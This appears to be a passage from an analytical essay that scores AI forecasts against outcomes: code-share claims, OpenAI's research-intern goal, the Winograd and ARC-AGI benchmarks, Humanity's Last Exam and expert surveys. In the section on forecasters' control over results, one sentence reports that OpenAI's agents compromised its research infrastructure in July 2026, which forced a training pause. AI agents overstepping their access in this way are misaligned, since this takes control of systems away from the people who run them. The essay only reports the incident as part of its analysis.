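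The AI companies are at the top of this range for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Their staff know the tools well, don't pay for them, and often get new models before anyone else. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself. It found that almost everyone inside OpenAI used Codex, while use by outside organisations was lower and more uneven. In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than fifty times as much text with the company's tools as in November 2025. Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI, but the gap they report between its staff and its customers doesn't make the product look better.

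The share of code written by AI depends on what is counted. Suppose a programmer adds 1,000 lines to a product in a week, and AI wrote 300 of them. That week AI also wrote 6,000 lines of test scripts and one-off analyses that the programmer ran once and deleted. AI wrote 30% of the code added to the product but 90% of all the code written that week. Counting finished contributions instead of lines, or excluding lines a person had rewritten, would also change the share.

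According to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026), Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, for which it is legally answerable, that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company also reported that code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

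Given these two numbers, Claude could write over 90% of Anthropic's code even if the company's engineers typed as much as ever. If people had written every line in 2024 and still wrote the same amount, with AI supplying all the growth, they would now write one line in 45, and the AI share would be 98%. The share would also rise if AI wrote longer code for the same job.

| Whose code | AI's share | Lateness ratio for 90% in six months |
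|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Amodei's word | 90% by October 2025 | At most 1.2 |
| Anthropic, on its securities filing | Over 90% in September 2026 | At most about 3 |
| Alphabet | About half, late 2025 | At least 1.3 |
| DX's customers | About 22%, late 2025 | At least 1.3 |

The first two ratios are upper limits because Anthropic may have passed 90% before the date of either statement. The last two are lower limits because the share was still below 90% when the companies measured it. By the most favourable measure, Amodei was at most about a month late. A listener in March 2025 would probably have taken "the code" to mean the world's code, and on that reading he was far off at his deadline. He also forecast that AI might be writing essentially all the code within twelve months, by March 2026. Anthropic's figure of over 90% six months later meets that forecast only if "essentially all"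 can mean nine lines in ten.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster programmers work, which is what most listeners wanted to know. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from the first half of 2026, gives one writer's estimates that AI made research engineers at the leading labs about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time the essay was written. At 1.6, an engineer does in 25 hours what used to take 40. That is a large gain, but far less than a reader might infer from "90% of the code", because engineers spend much of their time on the work that Amodei left to humans. A forecast about scores on a fixed coding benchmark, the kind that forecasting tournaments prefer, avoids the problem of whose code counts but is even less informative about speed.

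Amodei may not have foreseen how much better AI would become at coding than at other skills. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI in general had advanced about as he expected over three years, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

### OpenAI's research intern

On a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and warned that the company might fail completely to meet the goal. The goal had a clear deadline, but "intern" was an analogy, and interns range from students who need help with everything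 to people who nearly finish a paper over the summer.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". By then it had changed its description of the intern twice.

| Date | OpenAI's description of the intern |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Has the abilities of a research intern, runs on hundreds of thousands of chips and greatly speeds up human research |
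| March 2026 | Can take on tasks that would take a person a few days |
| September 2026 | Can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

In March, Pachocki made the goal easier to test by saying how long the tasks should be, in an interview reported by The Decoder. The September description weakened the goal again by limiting the tasks to "well-defined" ones, letting a human direct the work, and dropping the number of chips. This doesn't prove that OpenAI rewrote the definition to fit the result, since real interns also get well-defined tasks and supervision. But OpenAI published these conditions only when it announced that it had met them.

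OpenAI's evidence in September was mostly about how much its staff used the agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and across the research organisation agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. Staff were running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power. One team stopped holding its help sessions for colleagues with technical problems. These figures show that researchers found the agents useful, but not that the agents were like interns.

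OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, excluding unclear results. Success rates mostly rose from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. The definition also includes longer tasks of a few days.

### What the November figures add

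On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published new estimates that counted only tasks the agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Tasks given to agents | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
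| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code to run models for users | | 25% (August to mid-October) |

In seven months, the success rate roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. Even so, a month after OpenAI declared its goal met, its agents failed at about two-thirds of day-long tasks without human help. The definition sets no required success rate, and a supervisor might or might not be satisfied with a human intern who performed this way, depending on how much help each task needed.

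The trend is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code for running models, and never improve. Their overall success rate would still rise from 36% to 68% if researchers learned what the agents were good at and increased monitoring from a fifth of the tasks to four-fifths. The rate would fall if researchers came to trust the agents with harder work. OpenAI warned that the mix may have changed. It also revised its method for the November comparison, so the earlier figures in that report are not simply those from September.

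Researchers at OpenAI had mixed opinions of the agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", and said that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The median of 101 respondents would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had told The Information before the deadline that he would pick GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown's comparison is closer to the ordinary meaning of the goal than anything in the definition. A careful version would give the agent and real interns the same tasks and have someone mark the results without knowing who did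 which.

### When the predictor is also the judge

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out the day after the announcement that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result. Simon did much the same when he declared three of his four 1957 predictions fulfilled, but other people had largely brought about the events he was judging, while OpenAI was judging a system it was building itself.

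When OpenAI judges its own goal, a verdict of "met" is weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that OpenAI has built something most researchers would call an intern. Suppose also that the company would announce success 95% of the time if it had, and 60% of the time if it had not, because a vague definition makes it easy to claim success. The announcement should then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to only 61%. The same verdict from an outside judge who would also recognize a real success 95% of the time, but wrongly announce one only 10% of the time, would raise it to about 90%. These percentages are invented, but a verdict of "met" is generally weaker evidence the more often the judge would give it when it wasn't true. An admission of failure from OpenAI would have been very convincing.

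OpenAI had reasons to judge its progress generously, since success attracts investors and recruits, and missing a publicly announced goal would have been awkward. It also had reasons not to exaggerate, since a company that wants to avoid regulation gains little by telling the public that its machines are starting to do AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that as the company announced its progress, Pachocki was warning about the dangers of accelerating AI research and calling for mandatory safety rules.

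Publishing the success rates partly makes up for the lack of an outside judge, because readers can apply their own threshold. Someone who thinks an intern should finish half of all day-long tasks alone can see that the agents had not reached that level by October. But outsiders can't check which tasks OpenAI counted or how well its AI system graded them.

Outsiders also have trouble measuring how much AI contributes to AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that most benchmarks of AI research have no human results to compare with, or only results from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours, and that their problems often differ from the work that leading labs do. Experiments that compare researchers with and without AI are also very hard to run. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as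 before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the gain. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to make this estimate, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version. Anthropic's own estimate, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, relies partly on Claude's ratings. It also measures something different from OpenAI's success rates, so the two companies' figures can't be used to check each other.

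### Specification and control

The three predictions differed in how precisely they were specified, and the speakers differed in how much they could do to bring about the result. The lenient and strict ratios in the table use the readings above. For OpenAI's prediction, the lenient reading accepts the company's own verdict, and the strict reading requires agents to finish at least half of all day-long tasks without help.

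| | Hinton, 2016 | Amodei, March 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "Do better than radiologists" | Writing "the code" | Being a "research intern" |
| Threshold | None | 90% | None |
| Deadline | Five years, perhaps ten | Three to six months | September 2026 |
| Judge | None | None | OpenAI, by default |
| Control over the result | Very little | High at Anthropic, low elsewhere | High |
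| Lenient ratio | 0.6 | At most 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Strict ratio | At least 2 | At least 1.3 | Above 1 |

Amodei was the only one to give a numerical threshold, but the accuracy of his prediction still depends heavily on how one interprets it, because he didn't define what the percentage was a share of. That leaves as much room for argument as a phrase like "do better". He could have removed most of the doubt by adding a few words, such as "of the lines that Anthropic's engineers add to its products".

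The forecasters also differed in how much control they had over the outcome. Hinton's forecast depended on hospitals buying software, regulators approving it and doctors trusting it, none of which he controlled. Amodei could affect the share of code written by AI at Anthropic by telling his staff to use Claude, which the company also sells, but not across the industry. OpenAI chose how many researchers and chips to put into its agents and when to announce the result. As with Musk's few successes, keeping a promise of this kind is better evidence that a company can plan than that it can foresee what AI will do.

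A company can also miss its own target date because of decisions it controls. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system and paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. If it had stopped for several months, it might have missed its September target for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities.

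## Predictions about common-sense tests, reasoning puzzles and other benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Outsiders can count the right answers themselves, so there is less room for doubt than there was with OpenAI's research intern. AI systems reached high scores on several well-known benchmarks sooner than sceptics expected, but people still disagree about whether those scores showed the ability the tests were meant to measure.

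### Winograd schemas

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test of common sense made of paired sentences. He named the pairs *Winograd schemas* after Terry Winograd, who had published the original example in 1972. The best-known pair is about a trophy:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

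"It" means the trophy in the top sentence and the suitcase in the bottom one. People see this at once because they know how containers work. The sentences differ by only one word, so a program that always picks the nearer noun, or always picks the subject, gets one right and the other wrong. The examiner shows one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a guessing program will be right about half the time.

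Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, called the test "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of English text would probably not help much. In Winograd's example, a program must work out who "they" are when councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. The designers thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics about those words could reveal the answer. They expected a successful program to need knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, and thought the most likely route was to write that knowledge out in a formal language. A program would pass if it scored close to 100%. The designers gave no date but described the test as far beyond what AI could then do.

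### From chance to 90%

Six systems entered the only Winograd contest, held in New York in July 2016. The opening round had 60 pronoun questions taken mostly from existing books, which were easier to collect than true schemas. According to IEEE Spectrum, the scores ran from 32% to 58%, and random answers would have scored 44%. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz had tested a larger pool of questions on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91% of the time (*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, 2016). No system qualified for the final round, which would have used true schemas.

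Even the winner's score of 58%, or 35 right answers, is weak evidence of skill. If six programs had guessed independently, at least one would have done that well about one time in ten.

The organisers planned another contest for February 2018. One of them, Charlie Ortiz, told IEEE Spectrum he didn't think anybody would pass. The sponsor withdrew and the contest never took place, but Ortiz was almost certainly right. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original 285 sentences did so in 2018, scoring 57.1%.

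Scores then rose quickly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, both on a standard set of 273 sentences. The successful systems were language models, neural networks trained to predict words in enormous amounts of text and then trained further on pronoun problems. Ortiz's forecast would have been wrong if he had extended it by 21 months.

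The designers had thought the method that worked was unlikely to help. But whether 90.1% counts as a pass depends on the threshold. It is about what the 21 people scored in 2016, below the 95% that Kocijan and colleagues give for people on true schemas, and well short of "close to 100%".

### Whether common sense fell with the test

Two of the test's designers, Davis and Morgenstern, later wrote a paper with Kocijan concluding that AI had largely overcome the challenge without acquiring the common sense it was meant to detect.

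One reason was that some sentences were easier than they looked. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" often appears near "roof" but not near "tree", so word association gives the answer. Researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273, too few to explain most of the success. A system that scored 90.1% overall got 246 right, so even if it got all 37 easy ones, it also got 209 of the other 236, or 89%.

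Elazar and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2021. They attributed models' high scores to lax scoring, clues the designers had failed to remove, and training text that contained the knowledge the test was meant to probe. When they corrected for these, existing models' scores dropped sharply. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to explain why, or even to pick the right explanation from a list.

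In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. That April Ed Hovy, a language researcher, remarked that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Kocijan and colleagues judge that both were right, and Kocijan was the graduate student who first did much better than chance.

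Hofstadter was only partly right. He expected engineers to build tricks for one narrow kind of sentence, and the fine-tuning on pronoun problems fits that description. But the underlying technique was general, and larger language models went on to hold conversations, write software and prove theorems.

Several harder tests replaced the original. WinoGrande (2019) had about 44,000 crowd-written pronoun problems, on which people scored 94% and the best system 79%. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in March 2023. Kocijan and colleagues complain that WinoGrande's items are often flawed and rarely meet Levesque's rules. Other researchers built tests that also required an explanation, or that required matching captions to pictures. By 2022 Davis had collected 157 common-sense benchmarks.

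He and his co-authors doubted that any large set of short questions could adequately test common sense. They suggested asking a system to read a long document and answer freely, or to carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Chatbots and agents now do both every day, but nobody set a threshold for success, so we can't say exactly when they succeeded. By that looser standard, AI has overcome much of the barrier in language, some years after it beat the test. Progress on physical common sense is less clear, since home robots still struggle with unfamiliar objects.

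### Questions that were supposed to stump language models

Some sceptics named particular questions instead of building a benchmark. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He argued that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By early 2023 chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move.

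Because LeCun said "never", the first correct answer, about a year later, was enough to make his forecast wrong. He could reply that a right answer doesn't prove that a model has any picture of a moving table, and that later models had his public description of the case in their training text. The second point is a fair objection to testing models on his exact wording, but it is weaker against models that also handle new variations, such as a tray or a boat in place of the table.

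Other sceptics reported failures of GPT-3 without claiming that future models would fail too. In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis gave it a story about a person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In June 2022 Hofstadter reported that GPT-3 had given a date when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. Later models handle both. The reports were accurate about GPT-3, but readers who took them as forecasts of what language models would be unable to do were far too pessimistic.

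### How an ARC puzzle works

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a test that a system could not pass by memorising. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle uses grids of coloured squares and has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples.

One puzzle has three examples. Each shows a black grid with green lines on it beside a finished version of the same grid, in which some of the black squares have turned yellow.

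The solver compares the pairs to find the rule, which is to fill closed green shapes with yellow. Black squares outside the shapes stay black even when they touch a green square, and a shape with a gap in its outline stays black inside. The solver then gets a new, larger grid and has to produce the whole finished version. One wrong square makes the answer wrong, and the contest rules allow two attempts.

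Most people find such a puzzle easy, but it was very hard for the neural networks of 2019, which needed thousands of examples to learn a single rule. Chollet wrote that ARC did not seem approachable by any machine-learning technique existing at the time, including deep learning, but he did not say when that would change.

### From 20% to o3

The result of the earliest contest, in 2020, supported him. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams entered and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, such as "rotate" or "fill", until one fitted the examples, without any learning.

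In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered a $600,000 grand prize for a score of 85%. The contest drew 1,430 teams, and the best score rose to 53.5%. The main advance was *test-time training*, in which a system briefly retrains its own network on each puzzle's examples before answering it.

Few people published a date for 85%. Chollet came close in June 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted a language model would reach 80% within a year. That same month Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a 70% chance that three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computing and the right to retrain GPT-4o could make it outscore a typical untrained online worker. Nobody met those conditions, so his forecast has no Brier score. Conditional forecasts like this are common in AI, and most are never scored.

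*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report published that December, described the fact that the prize had gone unclaimed through five months of intense scrutiny as "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". On 20 December, the organisers announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% within their $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

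Chollet was too pessimistic. He had doubted that a score above 80% would come within twelve months, and it came in six. He had also said he would want to know how any such score was achieved. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, which was allowed, but the hidden puzzles followed different rules. He accepted o3 as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, but said it was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

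The report's mistake was to read too much into the unclaimed prize. The contest banned internet access and gave entrants little computing power, so the unclaimed prize was good evidence that no cheap, self-contained system could reach 85%, but poor evidence about what a rich laboratory could do in private. Go forecasters had been even further off. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in 2014 that machines might need ten more years to beat a top professional on equal terms. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, a lateness ratio of about 0.2.

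### ARC-AGI-2

The organisers were already preparing harder puzzles of the same type. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the 2024 results showed the benchmark needed an upgrade. When Chollet announced the o3 result, he forecast that o3 might score below 30% on the new version even with heavy computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored about 3%. His forecast about o3 was right, though very cautious. The claim about people is harder to check, because paid testers averaged about 60% and "smart" has no defined threshold.

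The best entry in the 2025 contest, from a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, reached 24%, so the grand prize for reaching 85% again went unclaimed. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* kept 85% as the objective but promised the grand prize to the top scorer regardless of score, because it was the benchmark's last year in the official contest.

They didn't need the safeguard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results released on 4 December. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. In that system, several copies of an openly available language model write small programs that turn the example inputs into the example outputs, test them, and pass them to a reviser that corrects the answers. It ran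 for twelve hours on four modest chips with no internet connection. Frieder credits many small improvements in design and training, none of them decisive.

These entries had to work within tight limits. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which did not face those limits, had already scored 84.6% in February 2026, less than a year after the benchmark's release.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the still grids with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to press buttons to learn what they do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. Players also score higher if they use fewer moves. People can solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1% at launch.

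Scores then depended heavily on the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it information and stores its notes. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness. In August NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%.

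ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, compares two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. It also cost less with the adapter because it could reuse earlier work. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

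The results of December 2026 had the same gap:

| System on ARC-AGI-3 | Provider adapter | Standard harness | Offline contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 81.2% | |
| Tufa Labs, contest winner | | | 72.56% |

A prediction made in March that AI would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by December would have come true with the adapter but failed with the standard harness or under contest rules, even though it specified a benchmark, a threshold and a date. The adapter is the better guide to capability, since a person playing the game also remembers what she was thinking a move ago, but the standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives each model the same help.

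The organisers offered a $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, which nobody has won. Offering a prize doesn't show when the sponsors expect someone to win it, so it can't be scored as a forecast. Faisal reports that the organisers are aiming to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones.

| Version | Released | When a system reached 85% | Time taken |
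|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024, with heavy computation | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By December 2026, within contest limits | At most 21 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | August or September 2026, with a helpful harness | 5 to 6 months |

The makers meant each version to be harder for AI than the last, yet each lasted for less time. The conditions differ from row to row, so the table doesn't give an exact rate of acceleration. But a forecaster who had used ARC-AGI-1's five years to predict how long its successors would last would have greatly overestimated.

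### Humanity's Last Exam

Forecasting tournaments covered the mathematical olympiad and several exam-style benchmarks, including MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI made their own forecast for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of about 2,500 questions, each with one checkable answer, that they collected from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best models they tested scored under 10%. They wrote that it was "plausible" that models could exceed 50% by the end of 2025.

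They didn't mention tools. A model that can search the web and run code is taking an open-book exam, and it might even find pages that discuss the questions. About two-fifths of the way through 2026, every reading of the forecast had come true, but only one had by its deadline:

| Reading of the forecast | Early score above 50% | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only questions, with tools | Grok 4 Heavy, July 2025, 50.7% | 0.5 |
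| All questions, with tools | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, 53.1% | 1.1 |
| All questions, without tools | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, 56.8% | 1.3 |

OpenAI reported exactly 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro with tools in December 2025, which matches the threshold but does not exceed it. The best score without tools that year was about 41%, from Gemini 3 Deep Think. Phan and colleagues had tested their own models on the whole exam without tools, so the bottom row is probably closest to what they meant. By that reading, the forecast missed by a little over three months.

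The forecast is still impressive, since the best score was in single figures when it was made. Because it called the outcome plausible, the miss doesn't show that it was wrong. If "plausible" meant a 30% chance, the Brier penalty for the miss is only 0.09, and if it meant 70%, the penalty is 0.49.

### Why a score doesn't always settle a prediction

A benchmark is **saturated** when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate better systems from worse ones. At the four effort settings from medium to maximum, GPT-6 Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter, and between 38.6% and 62.7% with the standard harness. A prediction that the next model would "do much better" could therefore come true only with the standard harness.

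When AI systems saturate a benchmark, its makers usually release a new version under the same name, as they did with ARC. Critics call this moving the goalposts. The ARC organisers answer that they aim to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, so the test has to change as the gap does. That is a sensible way to run a research programme, but a forecast has to name the version. Someone who predicted in 2023 that "ARC will stand until 2030" was wrong about ARC-AGI-1 but could keep claiming to be right as long as new versions appear.

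In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's makers estimated about 18% for a similar group of questions. Such errors make a given score harder to reach. If a tenth of an exam's official answers are wrong and a model never matches a wrong one, the model can't score more than 90%, and to score 50% it must get about 56% of the questions with correct official answers right.

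The human scores that define "human level" can be just as unreliable. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that the two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a public set. A machine scoring 75% would be well above the workers' average but far below both testers. Some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty between the two puzzle sets, but a forecast of "human-level performance on ARC" could have been off by years depending on which people set the standard.

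**Cost limits.** The o3 preview reached 85% on ARC-AGI-1 only by spending far more than the organisers' limit. The o3 released to customers in April 2025 was a different, cheaper model, and it scored 53% at its medium setting. A prediction that AI would reach 85% by the end of 2024 therefore came true only for a laboratory that could afford to exceed the limit. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost per task alongside the score because ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence.

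A barrier seems to fall earlier if forecasters ignore cost than if they set a fixed budget. The 2025 contest winner spent about $0.20 on each puzzle. Forecasters can reasonably ignore cost if they care about whether something is possible at all, but not if they want to know when a business could use it. The two dates may be only a year or two apart because costs fall quickly. For example, the best offline entries of 2026 scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the o3 preview had on the easier ARC-AGI-1, using hardware that a small company could rent.

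## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of researchers suffer less from selection bias than collections of public predictions do. In 2016 AI Impacts asked hundreds of researchers for predictions about one list of tasks, including some that executives seldom make promises about, such as winning at the video game Angry Birds.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) responded in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions. Respondents had spent less time in the field than a sample of those who did not respond (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations. These differences probably had little effect on the forecasts, since neither seniority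 nor citations predicted how soon a respondent expected human-level AI.

The list had 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each respondent saw four tasks chosen at random, and every task received at least 24 forecasts. The organisers asked when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

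### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half the respondents estimated the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers describe points on the same curve, so they should have matched, but they did not.

Respondents predicted slower automation when asked for a probability than when asked for a year, and the job of AI researcher is an extreme example. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent asked for a year gave a 50% chance of that job being automated within 50 years. The median respondent asked for a probability gave only a 10% chance over the same period. Later surveys found the same kind of gap. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply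 than people. The answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years when respondents named the year and within 34 years when they named the probability.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a bigger difference. In 2016 respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but an even chance of being able to take over every *job* only within 122 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time. Scott Alexander suggests in *Through a Glass Darkly* (Asterisk, June 2023) that most respondents formed their views on the spot, so small changes in wording changed their answers.

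Nobody knows which of the two question wordings produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the results from both. This choice affects how the 2016 respondents score, because the averaged forecasts gave 20 of the 32 tasks an even chance within ten years, while the medians from the year question alone gave 28 tasks that chance.

The result also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts have to use judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's three answers and in combining the curves. For the task of beating professional game testers at all Atari games, the 2017 paper averaged the curves and got a 50% chance by 2025. Another team later used the same answers but took the median of the numbers that set each curve's shape, which moved the 50% date to late 2033.

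### Levermore's score

In March 2023, Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the 32 forecasts using the answers to the year question. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, while the researchers' answers implied about 9.

He then calculated a Brier score, where lower is better. Respondents had given years for only three probabilities, so he rounded. If a task had a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted it as 10%. The table reconstructs his calculation.

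| Chance after rounding | Tasks | Achieved, in Levermore's judgement | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Another copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives 0.19.

Levermore also tested whether the researchers' predictions were generally too early or too late. Multiplying every predicted time by 1.5 would have given a score of 0.26 or 0.27, and multiplying by two-thirds would have given between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version of the post. Both are worse than the actual score, so the predicted dates as a whole were neither much too early nor much too late.

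But the average combines errors in opposite directions. Six tasks account for more than 70% of the penalty: transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, rebuilding a video scene from a new angle, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open question. The researchers had given each task a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years, and AI achieved all six within about six and a half. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

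The researchers' score of 0.21 was barely better than the 0.22 they would have got by giving every task a 28% chance, which also implies nine successes. Levermore found that they did know something about which tasks were easier, because randomly swapping their dates among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. That was a single random draw, and the average over all possible swaps of the rounded probabilities is about 0.27, which is still clearly worse than 0.21. Rounding probably hides some of the researchers' skill.

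### Judging what was feasible

Outsiders can see whether a laboratory has done a task, but not whether it could have done it within a year. Levermore therefore allowed an extra year. Writing about six and a half years after the survey, he tested the researchers' predictions for the first five and a half years, and counted a task as feasible by then if a laboratory had publicly done it by the time he wrote. As he acknowledges, this probably undercounts feasible tasks, because laboratories may have kept successes private or never tried.

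He also warns that his verdicts were somewhat subjective, and gives a 90% range of 7 to 15 for his count of 10 achieved tasks. Other judges disagreed with him. He ruled that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks, while Alexander counted that task as achieved in 2023. He also ruled that the Atari task had not been achieved, although Google DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on the standard set of Atari games in March 2020.

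Both tasks had a 10% chance in his table, so reversing either verdict adds 0.80 to the total penalty. Reversing the essay verdict raises the Brier score to 0.24, and reversing both raises it to 0.26. Changing these two debatable verdicts out of 32 therefore affects the score about as much as moving every date by a factor of 1.5.

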